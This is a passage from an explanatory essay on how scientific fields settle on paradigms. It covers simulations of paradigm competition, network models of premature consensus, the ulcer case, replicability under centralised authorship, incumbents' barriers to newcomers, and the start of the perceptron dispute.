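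*Modeling the Dynamics of Scientific Revolutions* (Wittenberg and Sterman, 1992) describes a simulation in which new paradigms appear at random, most often when members of the dominant paradigm are busy with its anomalies. Each new paradigm starts with five members, a confidence of 0.5, very few solved puzzles and no anomalies. In the first case tested, a new paradigm faced only a declining predecessor and took about 65 years to win over the whole field.

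### Paradigms 8 and 9

In one run with free competition, 11 of the 19 paradigms in the first 1,400 years never became dominant. Paradigm 8 appeared around year 199, while paradigm 5 was in crisis, and paradigm 9 followed about four years later. Paradigm 9 had 13 per cent more explanatory power, and between years 212 and 215 it had as many members as paradigm 8. But paradigm 8's members had been solving puzzles for four years longer, so they could present their approach more coherently and had slightly more confidence in it. This made paradigm 8 a little more attractive to people leaving paradigm 5, and their arrival raised its members' confidence further. Paradigm 8 took over the field, and paradigm 9 faded away.

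An early lead did not always bring lasting success. Paradigm 8 was in crisis by about year 545, when paradigm 13 appeared. Paradigm 13 had very little explanatory power, yet it became dominant within about 35 years. Its members then quickly ran out of puzzles it could solve, and it collapsed. Paradigm 14, which started about 20 years after paradigm 13, was dominant by around year 625 and remained so for more than two centuries. It defeated a challenger that appeared shortly before year 750, when confidence in paradigm 14 was still high.

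### The odds of becoming dominant

To find out how typical such stories were, Sterman and Wittenberg ran the simulation 57 times, each for 2,000 simulated years. Only the explanatory power of the paradigms and the random timing of new ones varied. They dropped the first and last five paradigms of each run, which left 1,026. Of these, 350 became dominant at some point.

They then fitted a statistical formula that estimates a new paradigm's chance of becoming dominant from the conditions at its birth. If it has no rivals apart from the reigning paradigm, the formula is

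P = 1/(1 + exp(−(5.44 + 0.000686C − 7.27K)))

where P is the probability of becoming dominant, C is the new paradigm's explanatory power, and K is confidence in the reigning paradigm, on the scale from 0 to 1. For a new paradigm of average power, C is about 371. If K is 0.5, the expression in the inner brackets comes to 5.44 + 0.25 − 3.64 = 2.06, and P is about 89 per cent. If K is 0.9, the sum is −0.85 and P falls to about 30 per cent. Raising C to 800, the highest value the simulation allowed, brings it up only to about 36 per cent.

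Other new challengers reduce the chance further. The formula subtracts 1.43 from the sum if there is one and 4.99 if there are two.

| Confidence in the reigning paradigm (K) | No other challenger, C = 371 | No other challenger, C = 800 | One other challenger, C = 371 | Two other challengers, C = 371 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 91% | 65% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 65% | 71% | 30% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 36% | 9% | 0.3% |

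More than doubling a paradigm's explanatory power, from 371 to 800, helps it about as much as a drop of 0.04 in confidence in the reigning paradigm, though the estimated effect of explanatory power was not statistically significant. Using only these conditions at birth, the formula classified 83 per cent of the paradigms correctly, compared with 66 per cent for predicting failure every time.

These figures come from the 1993 working paper. *Competition and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution* (Wittenberg and Sterman, 1993) reports the same coefficients. The abstract of the journal version, *Path Dependence, Competition, and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution* (Sterman and Wittenberg, 1999), repeats the conclusions without the numbers.

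### Why explanatory power matters later

Explanatory power hardly affects which paradigm wins, but it does affect how long the winner lasts. Under the formula for difficulty, a new paradigm's puzzles are easy however weak the paradigm is, because few of them have been solved yet. After 20 solved puzzles, difficulty (D) is 0.1 for a paradigm with explanatory power (C) of 200 and 0.025 for one with 800. Neither group of scientists is in serious trouble at that point, so recruits have little reason to prefer the stronger paradigm. The gap matters after a few hundred solved puzzles, but by then one of the two paradigms may have no members left.

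How much of its potential a paradigm fulfilled also depended on confidence in the reigning paradigm when it appeared. Most paradigms that appeared while that confidence was still above about 0.8 failed, but the few that survived grew slowly, and their ideas had time to develop before they attracted many followers. These survivors stayed dominant for much longer if their explanatory power was high.

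Paradigms that appeared when confidence in the dominant one was already below about 0.4 had a much easier start, because scientists were looking for an alternative and joined in large numbers. But they applied the new paradigm to difficult problems before its members had agreed on methods and standards. Anomalies accumulated, confidence fell, and even powerful paradigms could collapse early. Sterman and Wittenberg concluded that weak competition makes a new paradigm more likely to become dominant but can also shorten its dominance.

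Field-builders have reason to hesitate before enlarging a promising young school as fast as money allows. Rapid recruitment helps the school compete with its rivals, but it may also bring in more people than its methods can yet support. The simulation cannot be used to estimate the right pace for an actual field, because its years and puzzles do not correspond to measured quantities.

### Assumptions that favour the result

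The result depends partly on the assumption that larger schools attract more recruits. If scientists in the model instead joined whichever school had the best recent results, regardless of its size, small newcomers would probably have a better chance.

The starting conditions matter at least as much. Every new paradigm in the model begins with five members, the same confidence and almost no solved puzzles. The model therefore cannot represent a paradigm whose first achievement is more impressive than its competitors', such as Franklin's theory of electricity, which had explained the Leyden jar. Explanatory power here means only how far a paradigm can go before its puzzles become hard, which nobody could observe at the beginning. The simulation did not test whether other advantages, such as accuracy or speed in solving the first puzzles, affect which paradigm wins.

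The statistical analysis may also understate the role of quality. Its formula uses a paradigm's own explanatory power without comparing it with that of its rivals. In some runs all the paradigms had the same power (200, 300 or 400, depending on the run), so quality could not have separated winners from losers. A more informative analysis would compare pairs of simultaneous challengers to measure how often the stronger one won and how large its advantage had to be to overcome the other's head start.

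The result also reflects evidence, not just luck. Confidence in the reigning paradigm is the strongest influence in the formula apart from the presence of several challengers, and it falls because the paradigm has accumulated anomalies and stopped making progress. Sterman and Wittenberg classed this confidence as context because it lies outside the new paradigm, but it partly reflects evidence that the existing approach is failing. This suggests that a challenger depends much more on the incumbent's weakness than on its own hidden strength. The founder of a school can learn something about the incumbent's condition and the number of rivals before starting, but could not have predicted the tiny difference in confidence that separated paradigms 8 and 9.

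Other models suggest that a paradigm may never become dominant, and that one that does can lose its dominance. De Langhe (2018), in *An Agent-Based Model of Thomas Kuhn's The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, simulated scientists who respond to one another's papers. Adoption makes a paradigm more productive, because researchers who agree on fundamentals can specialise, as in Adam Smith's division of labour. But their papers also use up the paradigm's opportunities, which eventually drives scientists elsewhere. De Langhe argued that these two effects are enough to produce normal science, crisis and revolution. *Phase transitions in Paradigm models* (2013) deals with how ideas spread through a population while new ideas keep arriving. It likens the disappearance of any dominant paradigm to the change from order to disorder in physics, as when a heated magnet loses its magnetism. A field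 in that disordered state would remain divided however large a head start one school had.

Some of these models' results match those of Sterman and Wittenberg's model, but that is weak confirmation because the models start from similar assumptions about how ideas or schools attract people. They also omit much that could matter in a real field, such as journal editors who reject unfamiliar work.

### From a simulation to a real field

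Wittenberg's early criticism of Sterman also applies to their joint model. The historical record could contradict a model of an actual scientific revolution, but this is a model of Kuhn's theory. It takes both its assumptions and the behaviour it should reproduce from Kuhn's writings, so its success shows that the theory is consistent, but not that science works as Kuhn described.

Wittenberg also doubted that any such model could fully capture Kuhn's account of science. Kuhn denied that scientists share a procedure that would settle the choice between theories, but a computer model has to give them one. Kuhn's history of astronomy illustrates the difficulty. Wittenberg noted that Copernicus's system did not surpass Ptolemy's in accuracy until more than half a century after Copernicus died. Its early supporters valued other qualities, including its mathematical harmony, and developed it until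 later astronomers could adopt it for its accuracy. Wittenberg thought Sterman's 1985 model fitted the later converts but left out the early supporters. The joint model doesn't explain early supporters either, whom someone starting a field would most need to understand, because it simply gives every paradigm its first five members.

The simulation shows that a field can choose a weaker approach even when its members solve real puzzles, notice failures and change their minds, and without their being foolish or dishonest. A school's success therefore does not prove that it was the best one available. But the figure of 57 is not evidence of how often chemists or economists have made this mistake, and running the simulation more times would not make it so.

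Researchers can test models of science against data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* traces the first agent-based model of science to the sociologist Nigel Gilbert in 1997. Gilbert tried to reproduce patterns that others had measured, including the growth rate of publications and the distribution of citations among papers. A similar test of how early leads grow would need records of which school of thought each researcher belonged to and which one each new doctoral student joined.

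The most useful measure would be the difference between a school's share of existing researchers and its share of new recruits. If a school with 60 per cent of a field regularly attracts 60 per cent of the students, its lead is likely to persist without growing much. If it attracts 75 per cent, it is on the way to dominance. Its growth would look the same whether students were following the crowd or the better ideas, so to separate the two, researchers would need cases where the same rival approaches started in several countries with different local leads. If the same approach became dominant everywhere, its merits would be the more likely explanation. If each country settled on whichever approach had started there first, the early lead was probably the cause.

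## When agreement helps a field and when it comes too soon

A field that settles on an approach because of an early lead may still do well, since agreement is useful in itself. But researchers can agree before anyone has properly tested the alternatives. Philosophers have tried to work out how long a field should keep disagreeing, and a few researchers have measured how reliable findings are when the people who confirm them all work together.

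### What shared commitments make possible

Kuhn made the case for agreement in *The Essential Tension*, a talk he gave in 1959 at a University of Utah conference on identifying scientific talent. The Soviet launch of Sputnik had prompted the United States government to spend heavily on science education. Kuhn argued that creative scientists need *convergent thinking*, meaning work that takes a settled consensus for granted, just as much as *divergent thinking*, the freedom to reject accepted ideas and go off in different directions. The usual view at the time emphasized divergent thinking.

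Kuhn argued that without convergent thinking, scientists would keep changing theories and never take one far enough to make progress. Convergent work also tends to produce the surprises that eventually change the consensus. Someone with only a vague idea of what should happen can explain almost any result. Astronomers who calculated the motion of the Moon's perigee from Newton's theory had an exact figure, so they knew something was wrong when it didn't match their observations.

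A field needs both kinds of thinking. Kuhn later pointed out that if all scientists applied the same rule to the same evidence, they would all make the same choice at the same time. Nobody would then develop a new theory while others defended the old one, and that division of effort is how a field finds out what each theory can do. Andersen (2024), in *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science*, notes that Kuhn's argument assumes individuals working within isolated disciplines. The right balance may differ for large teams that cross disciplines.

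Researchers also need common standards for judging one another's results. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024) gives two examples: economists ask whether a study has identified a cause, and computer scientists ask whether a system beats the best existing one. Without such standards, researchers could not tell which new work was good. They also need a reason to trust colleagues whose methods they can't check, and shared training helps provide one.

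A field can agree on how to judge approaches long before it agrees on which one is best. Most arguments about premature agreement concern the second kind of agreement.

### Six doctors and two drugs

In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a model from two economists to study communities that already agree on how to judge results and have to find out which of two methods works better. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with the example of doctors choosing between drugs.

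The doctors know that an old drug cures half of their patients. A new drug cures either slightly more or slightly fewer, and they don't know which. In each round, every doctor gives a fixed number of patients the drug she currently thinks is better. She then uses her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with to revise her opinion of the new drug by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. She learns nothing from the old drug's results, because she already knows its success rate. If the new drug is better but every doctor comes to prefer the old one, nobody tries the new one again and they never discover their mistake.

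Suppose there are six doctors and the new drug cures 60 per cent of patients, but the doctors know only that the figure is either 60 or 40 per cent. Dr Ames and Dr Bell each think there is a 60 per cent chance that the new drug is better, so each gives it to ten patients. The other four put the chance at 40 per cent and prescribe the old drug. Ames is unlucky and cures only three patients, while Bell cures six. Under Bayes's rule, each cure multiplies the odds in favour of the new drug by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5.

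If all six doctors see all the results, they see nine cures and eleven failures, so they divide their odds by 1.5 twice. Ames and Bell go from 60 per cent to 40 per cent, and the others go from 40 to 23. All six now prescribe the old drug for good.

Now suppose the doctors are in a ring, each in touch with only two neighbours, and Ames and Bell are on opposite sides. Ames and her neighbours see only her bad results and lose faith in the new drug. Bell sees only her own six cures and four failures, so her confidence in the drug rises from 60 to 77 per cent. Her two neighbours see the same results, so their confidence rises from 40 to 60 per cent and they start prescribing it. In the next round three doctors test the drug, and their results begin to reach Ames's side of the ring.

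Zollman ran simulations of this kind for groups of three to ten researchers, and for every possible network of six. Groups with more links settled faster but were less likely to settle on the better method. Zollman later found that stubbornness can have the same benefit as having fewer links, because researchers with strong initial opinions keep testing a method after a run of bad luck. But Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that a group that is stubborn and also has few links learns so slowly that it may look as if it will never agree. Zollman therefore recommended *transient diversity*, disagreement that lasts long enough for researchers to test rival approaches and then gives way to agreement.

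### When the number of links matters

Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the benefit of sparse communication usually disappeared. Zollman had set the two methods' success rates at 0.5 and 0.501, and each researcher ran 1,000 trials per round. With rates that close, the better method looks worse than the old one in about 46 per cent of these batches. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the better rate to 0.51 in a group of ten, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group fell below two percentage points. The advantage disappeared at 0.525, where only about 5 per cent of batches are misleading.

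Larger groups also had less to gain from isolation. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rates, the fully connected group chose the better method in 99.12 per cent of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring chose it in every run, a gain of less than one percentage point, but took 1,977 rounds, about a hundred times as long.

The effect therefore needs a small group, little data per round and two methods of nearly equal quality. Rosenstock and colleagues also thought it odd to respond to a shortage of good data by sharing less of it. They preferred to have some researchers keep testing the less promising method, or to require more data before anyone accepts a conclusion. In a related model where members often tried the method they thought worse, fully connected groups did better than rings.

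New research fields seem likely to meet at least two of the conditions, since they are small and have few results. Under the third condition, that the methods are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one matters little. At Zollman's original rates, a community that does so loses one success in every thousand attempts. But real approaches can improve at different speeds, and a field could lose a great deal by choosing the wrong one before the difference shows. In Sterman and Wittenberg's simulation, a weak paradigm's disadvantage appeared only after a few hundred solved puzzles.

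The model also assumes that everyone can recognise a success, as doctors can when a patient recovers. Wu and O'Connor acknowledge that scientists often disagree about what the evidence shows and which results are comparable. In a field that has no paradigm yet, this may be the main disagreement, in which case sharing results with more or fewer people will not resolve it.

### Did one study bury the bacterial theory of ulcers?

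Zollman's historical example is peptic ulcer disease. Since the nineteenth century, some doctors had blamed ulcers on stomach acid and others on bacteria. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, but he had used a stain unsuitable for detecting the spiral bacteria involved. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with success, but he could not publish his results, and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* around 1980 and shared a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that it is the main cause of ulcers.

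In Zollman's account, each scientist had good reason to believe Palmer's study, which was large and looked careful. But they all read it and gave up on bacteria at about the same time. If fewer people had known about it, some might have continued the search.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether scientists were still pursuing the bacterial theory when Palmer published. They searched a medical database for English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, and analysed the 162 relevant ones they could obtain. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. The word "acid" or a related term appeared in 145. Almost nobody was working on the bacterial theory by then, so Palmer could hardly have caused scientists to abandon it.

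Radomski and colleagues give other reasons for the theory's decline. Researchers had failed to reproduce earlier results that linked particular bacteria to ulcers. Surgeons could treat ulcers fairly well by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. Many doctors had also come to blame stress, especially after ulcers spread among soldiers in the Second World War. Radomski and colleagues add that when a flawed result reaches more people, more people have a chance to notice the flaw. They also doubt that historians will easily find another case to replace this one.

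Their sample leaves out work in other languages and cannot show when or why interest faded before 1943. But it removes the best-known historical evidence that too much communication can mislead a whole field. Ulcer researchers may still have agreed too soon, but for a more ordinary reason, since doctors with a tolerable treatment feel less need to keep looking for the underlying cause.

### Competing for credit

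Scientists may also spread out over rival approaches without being isolated or stubborn. The philosophers Philip Kitcher (1990) and Michael Strevens (2003) argued that ambition can cause this even when everyone agrees which approach is most promising. As Wu and O'Connor summarise the reasoning, fewer people work on the less promising approach, so each has a better chance of getting the credit if it succeeds.

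Competition for a prize could keep some researchers on an approach that is less likely to succeed. Suppose 100 researchers can choose between approach A, which has a 60 per cent chance of success, and approach B, which has a 20 per cent chance. If an approach succeeds, the researchers who chose it share one prize equally, and the number working on it doesn't affect its chance of success. If all 100 choose A, each can expect 0.6/100 = 0.006 of a prize. Someone who moves to B alone can expect 0.2, so people will keep moving until both approaches offer the same expected share. That happens with 75 researchers on A and 25 on B, because 0.6/75 and 0.2/25 both equal 0.008. If the researchers cared only about working on the approach most likely to succeed, all 100 would choose A.

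Sterman and Wittenberg assume the reverse, that large schools attract recruits because they are large. Both effects probably exist, and their relative strength may depend on who awards the credit. If an independent test can show that approach B has worked, its 25 supporters can hope for credit. If supporters of A edit the journals and decide which results are important, success with B may bring little reward, and people will join the larger school.

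Wu and O'Connor also caution that competition for credit may not produce the best division of labour. They suggest that funders give most of their money to the leading approach and reserve smaller amounts for others, with long grants for laboratories that could not easily change direction. When experts disagree about which proposals are promising, a funder could reject the clearly weak ones and choose among the rest by a weighted lottery. They also suggest compensating people who work on unlikely ideas, because they take a larger career risk for everyone's benefit.

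### Agreement among close colleagues

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, measured how much independence matters in practice, which models cannot show. They took 51,292 published claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular gene, and compared them with results from a large programme of robot-run experiments. They counted a claim as replicated if the experimental results pointed in the same direction, which would happen by chance for about half the claims.

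They then looked only at drug effects that the robots had found consistently under different conditions. Claims that mostly rested on a single paper replicated 19.0 per cent more often than expected by chance. The best-supported claims, with about seven papers each, replicated 45.5 per cent more often than expected by chance. Repeated findings were therefore generally more reliable, but how much each repetition added depended on who had done it.

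Danchev and colleagues took 2,493 claims, each supported by several papers, and measured how centralised the community behind each claim was. In a centralised community, a few people appear as authors on most of the papers. When centralisation was the only factor considered, a claim's odds of replicating in the most centralised communities were 0.36 times its odds in the least centralised. If a claim had a 75 per cent chance of replicating in the least centralised community, it would have about a 52 per cent chance in the most centralised. Claims with many supporting papers from a centralised community were about as likely to replicate as claims from a single paper.

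Two papers about the same claim were also more likely to reach the same conclusion if they shared an author (98.9 per cent of the time) than if they did not (88.9 per cent). Someone who judged these claims by how often the papers agreed would have put the most trust in work by overlapping teams.

The study cannot prove that centralisation caused the failures. Independent teams may be drawn to effects that are easy to reproduce, which would create the same pattern. The study also tested separate claims about genes, so it provides little direct evidence about whether a whole field has chosen a good approach.

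Duede and Evans argue that the problem is more general. As researchers come to share methods, data and collaborators, they understand and trust one another's work more. Each new confirmation then makes them feel more certain, even though it is less independent of the last and so adds less evidence. Repeating a study with the same methods may only reproduce the conditions of the original laboratory. A stronger test is *conceptual replication*, in which researchers look for the same phenomenon with different methods and data.

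Duede and Evans also explain why a method can look better at first than it does later. Its inventors choose the problems it handles best, so early successes exaggerate how widely it will work. They cite AI's long preference for rule-based systems over neural networks as a case where such successes crowded out a rival method. Their paper is an argument with no new data, and Evans also co-wrote the gene study, so the two papers are not independent support for the same conclusion.

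### How AI tools narrow the range of topics

Researchers can also converge because they all adopt the same tool. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods, and it found 310,957, or 0.75 per cent. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Among scientists who began as junior members of teams, those who used AI led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

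Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics using software that turns each paper's text into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. From each discipline, they took 1,000 random papers that used AI and 1,000 that didn't, and measured how far the most distant paper in each group lay from the group's centre. They repeated this 1,000 times and found that the papers that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent smaller range than the others. The difference appeared in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. They thought this was mainly because researchers who use AI choose topics with plenty of data.

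Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI work. In Zollman's model, researchers who have less contact explore more widely. In this case, researchers had less contact but still crowded onto the same topics, presumably because the same data and tools attracted them all. Keeping groups apart may not preserve much variety if they all start with the same data and tools.

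Hao and colleagues describe AI as shrinking the range of topics that science covers, but they compared AI papers with other papers, which does not show that science as a whole became narrower. They also accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and most of their data come from the years before large language models.

AI can also push researchers the other way, toward neglected topics. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) examines AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins. In 2021, AlphaFold2 gave biologists hundreds of thousands of predicted structures almost overnight. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins that already had one. This fits the explanation that researchers choose topics that have data. A funder who wants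 a field to explore more widely could therefore pay for data on neglected topics.

### Telling earned agreement from premature agreement

To judge whether a field agreed too soon, it is usually best to start with the approach that lost. In Zollman's model, a community that wrongly gives up on the new drug stops collecting evidence about it. In a real field, one can check when anyone last seriously tested the losing approach, and whether that test could have detected a success. Palmer's study was large enough to do so, but it used the wrong stain.

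If success is easy to measure, researchers can also calculate whether their trials were large enough. They need roughly 100 attempts to distinguish a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 50 per cent, and about a million to distinguish 50.1 per cent from 50 per cent. A field that chose between two similar methods after a few hundred attempts agreed too soon, even if it happened to choose correctly.

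The number of confirmations is a weaker sign. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (2019), a mathematical study of how communities choose between models, concluded that repeated confirmation is not enough to reach the truth. It helps more to know whether the confirmations came from people with different teachers, methods and data. A field of twenty people may lack this variety and may have to ask researchers in a neighbouring field to check its central results.

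How the disagreement ended also matters. Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar gave people outside his circle a reason to accept his theory. Agreement is less impressive if the dissenters lost their funding or could not place their students in jobs. But a field need not convince everybody, and electricians were right not to wait for the Abbé Nollet to accept Franklin's theory.

Finally, one can ask researchers what result would change their minds. If they give similar and specific answers, they share a standard by which a rival approach could still win. If they all use the same approach but cannot say what would count against it, their agreement probably comes more from training and reputation than from evidence.

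## How established groups keep newcomers out, and what reopens a field

A rival approach can fail despite good evidence, because its supporters also need publications, readers, jobs, grants and equipment. A field's *incumbents*, the researchers who hold its influential positions, have some control over most of these. *Newcomers* are people trying to enter the field or change it.

### Where newcomers meet resistance

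Peer review is the most visible obstacle. Journals and conferences choose reviewers who succeeded under the current approach. Bao, Lu and Li (2026) review the research on this in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* and report that reviewers demand more evidence for claims that contradict textbooks. That is often sensible, since many such claims are wrong. But peer review doesn't always work against new ideas. Bao, Lu and Li also cite evidence that journal reviewers tend to favour novel manuscripts, and that editors prefer novel work even among papers with equal reviewer scores.

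A newcomer can also publish work and find no readers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that readers with too many papers to get through look for links to work they already know. Authors therefore present their work as an extension of famous papers, which then collect even more citations. Readers can easily skip an idea that doesn't extend one of those famous papers.

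Hiring and training keep newcomers out more slowly. Students learn the tools of the dominant approach, and later they sit on the committees that choose the next generation. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) notes that for most of the period up to the mid-1990s, AI students had to master the programming languages LISP or Prolog. These suit logical rules but are awkward for building neural networks, so students interested in neural networks spent part of their training on tools they would hardly use. Hiring committees deliberate in private, so their influence is harder to measure than that of journals or funders.

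Grant panels seem to be more conservative than journals. Bao and colleagues cite several studies in which panels marked down novel proposals, partly because few people are qualified to judge a new approach. A researcher may therefore get her new work published while funders still prefer her old work.

Equipment can favour incumbents even if nobody decides to exclude newcomers. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, designed to fix weaknesses in standard image-recognition networks, such as trouble with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips built for standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips designed for Transformers, the networks behind most language models, may similarly hold back other ways of generating text. A shared benchmark, on which everyone reports scores, can also favour people who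 have spent years tuning their methods to it, but it gives outsiders a chance to beat incumbents in a way they find hard to dismiss.

Established researchers sometimes go further and declare a subject unscientific, which sociologists call *boundary work*. The other obstacles can all keep newcomers out without anyone intending it, so a shortage of newcomers is not in itself evidence of suppression.

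### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. This is hard to test by comparing fields that have a dominant figure with fields that don't, because leading scientists tend to work where research is already going well. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) avoided this problem by studying early deaths, which remove a leader for reasons unrelated to the field's ideas.

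"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" starts with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, selected by citations, grants, patents, prizes and academy memberships. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61, and about 41 per cent died suddenly.

Azoulay and colleagues then built small subfields around these stars' papers. They started with each paper a star had published as last author, the position life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory, in the last five years of life. For each one, software from PubMed, a database of medical research, listed other papers on similar topics. The software compares titles, abstracts and subject keywords, but not citations or co-authorship, so a subfield can include scientists who don't know one another. For example, the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz died in 2003,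 and one of his papers, on how yeast forms spores, led to a list of 72 related papers. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields, with an average of 76 papers each at the time of the star's death.

For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues looked for papers from the same journal and year whose last author was a living star. That star had to be within five years of the deceased star's age, and the papers had to have similar numbers of authors and citations. One match for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The matching produced 31,142 comparison subfields. The researchers measured how much a subfield's output changed after its star died, then subtracted the change in the comparison subfields over the same years. Before the deaths, output in the two groups had followed similar trends.

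After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by people who had never written with the star rose by 8.6 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 3 to 15 per cent. Together, these people had published about 3.3 papers a year in the average subfield, so the rise amounts to one extra paper per subfield every three or four years. The increase grew over time, and after five years it made up for the co-authors' lost output.

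The extra papers were unusually influential. The number in the most-cited 1 per cent of all biomedical papers rose by 38 per cent, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise. They addressed central questions with ideas from elsewhere, since the growth came from papers that cited nothing within the subfield. Most of their authors had published little or nothing there before, so the star's established rivals did not take over. The new papers did not overturn the existing work, and Azoulay and colleagues compare the change to many small revolutions.

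### Did the stars shut anyone out?

Few of the stars held posts that would have let them keep people out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, three of the 452 sat on grant panels at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues therefore looked for other barriers. For each of several measures, they split the subfields into two groups and compared how much work by outsiders increased in each.

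| Measure used to split the subfields | Change in papers by non-collaborators, lower group | Change in papers by non-collaborators, higher group |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | +4% | +13% |
| Star's total NIH funding | +1% | +18% |
| *Most-cited stars only:* how tightly the subfield's authors collaborate | +14% | +7% |
| *Most-cited stars only:* editorials written by the star's collaborators | +16% | +9% |
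| *Most-cited stars only:* collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |
| *Most-cited stars only:* collaborators on NIH grant panels | +14% | −8% |

Outsiders moved in mainly where the star had been especially eminent. Fewer came where the star's collaborators were close-knit or influential. This suggests that an eminent scientist's presence discourages outsiders, and that her allies can keep discouraging them after she dies. But several of these differences could easily be due to chance. The deaths were close to random but the influence of a star's collaborators was not, so Azoulay and colleagues treat these comparisons only as correlations.

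The study is good evidence that a star's presence reduces other people's work in her subfield. It does not prove suppression, because outsiders could stay away simply because they expect her to solve the best problems first, or to do their kind of work better than they could.

It is also unclear whether science as a whole loses anything. The people who moved into these subfields did not publish more in total, so they must have done less work elsewhere. In the abstract of a 2018 draft, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long", but they left this out of the published abstract. In the published article, they also suggest that gatekeeping may help a field at its inception by letting members build on shared assumptions. They could not test this because all the subfields they studied belonged to a mature discipline.

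Planck's remark has had little support as a claim about age, and a scientist's position may matter more. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies rarely found that older scientists were slower than younger ones to accept revolutionary ideas. Bao and colleagues give the example of plate tectonics, which senior geologists accepted sooner than junior ones did.

### Crowded fields

A field can also become hard to change because it publishes too much. Chu and Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, comparing citation patterns in subjects that published few papers a year with those in subjects that published many.

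Citations were more concentrated when a subject published more papers. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the subject published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000. The least-cited half's share fell from 43.7 per cent to just over 20 per cent.

The most-cited papers also changed rank less from year to year in larger subjects. Chu and Evans ranked each subject's 50 most-cited papers and calculated how closely the ranking matched the next year's, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The figure was about 0.25 for subjects with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for those with 100,000.

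They also measured *disruption*. A paper scores above zero if later papers tend to cite it without citing the work it was based on, as if it had replaced that work. About 49 per cent of new papers scored above zero in subjects with 1,000 papers a year, 27 per cent in those with 10,000 and 13 per cent in those with 100,000.

Chu and Evans argue that overloaded readers fall back on famous papers, and that so many new ideas compete for attention that none can build up a following. Among papers from 1980 that eventually reached the top 0.1 per cent, those in small subjects typically took nine years, which is consistent with readers gradually passing them on. Those in the largest subjects typically took less than a year, which leaves little time for a following to build up. A new paper in a large subject was also less likely to ever reach the top 0.1 per cent.

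Large subjects are usually old ones too, so the effect of size could be an effect of age. Chu and Evans separate the two in the paper's *Supplementary Information*. Within a subject, a tenfold increase in papers raised the year-to-year match in rankings by only 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. By that estimate, growing from 1,000 to 100,000 papers would add 0.18, far less than the gap of 0.49 in the simple comparison. Rankings in small subjects probably also change more by chance, because only a few citations separate one paper from the next.

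Chu and Evans say they cannot rule out other causes. The same papers could stay famous because nothing better has appeared, or because authors cite them out of habit while working on something new. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a post about the study on the Infoproc blog, calls the argument plausible but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can test on its own. CRISPR gene editing and deep learning both spread quickly through very large fields.

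If Chu and Evans are right, waiting for established researchers to retire will not reopen a crowded field. They found that the same authors cited famous papers more as their field grew, and that the field's size when an author entered it mattered much less. Their results also somewhat support the idea that a field is easier to redirect early, since one that publishes a few hundred papers a year does not yet have this problem.

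### The perceptron dispute

Neural networks are a useful test case because AI researchers rejected the approach before it became dominant. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt began to develop *perceptrons*, machines that used simplified neurons to learn to classify patterns. Each neuron multiplied its inputs by adjustable weights, added the results, and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold. The machine learned by changing the weights after mistakes. Researchers in *symbolic AI* instead wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. Both groups had military support at first. According to Communications of the ACM, the US Navy funded Rosenblatt's laboratory, while the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research supported the early work of Marvin Minsky, a leader of symbolic AI at MIT.

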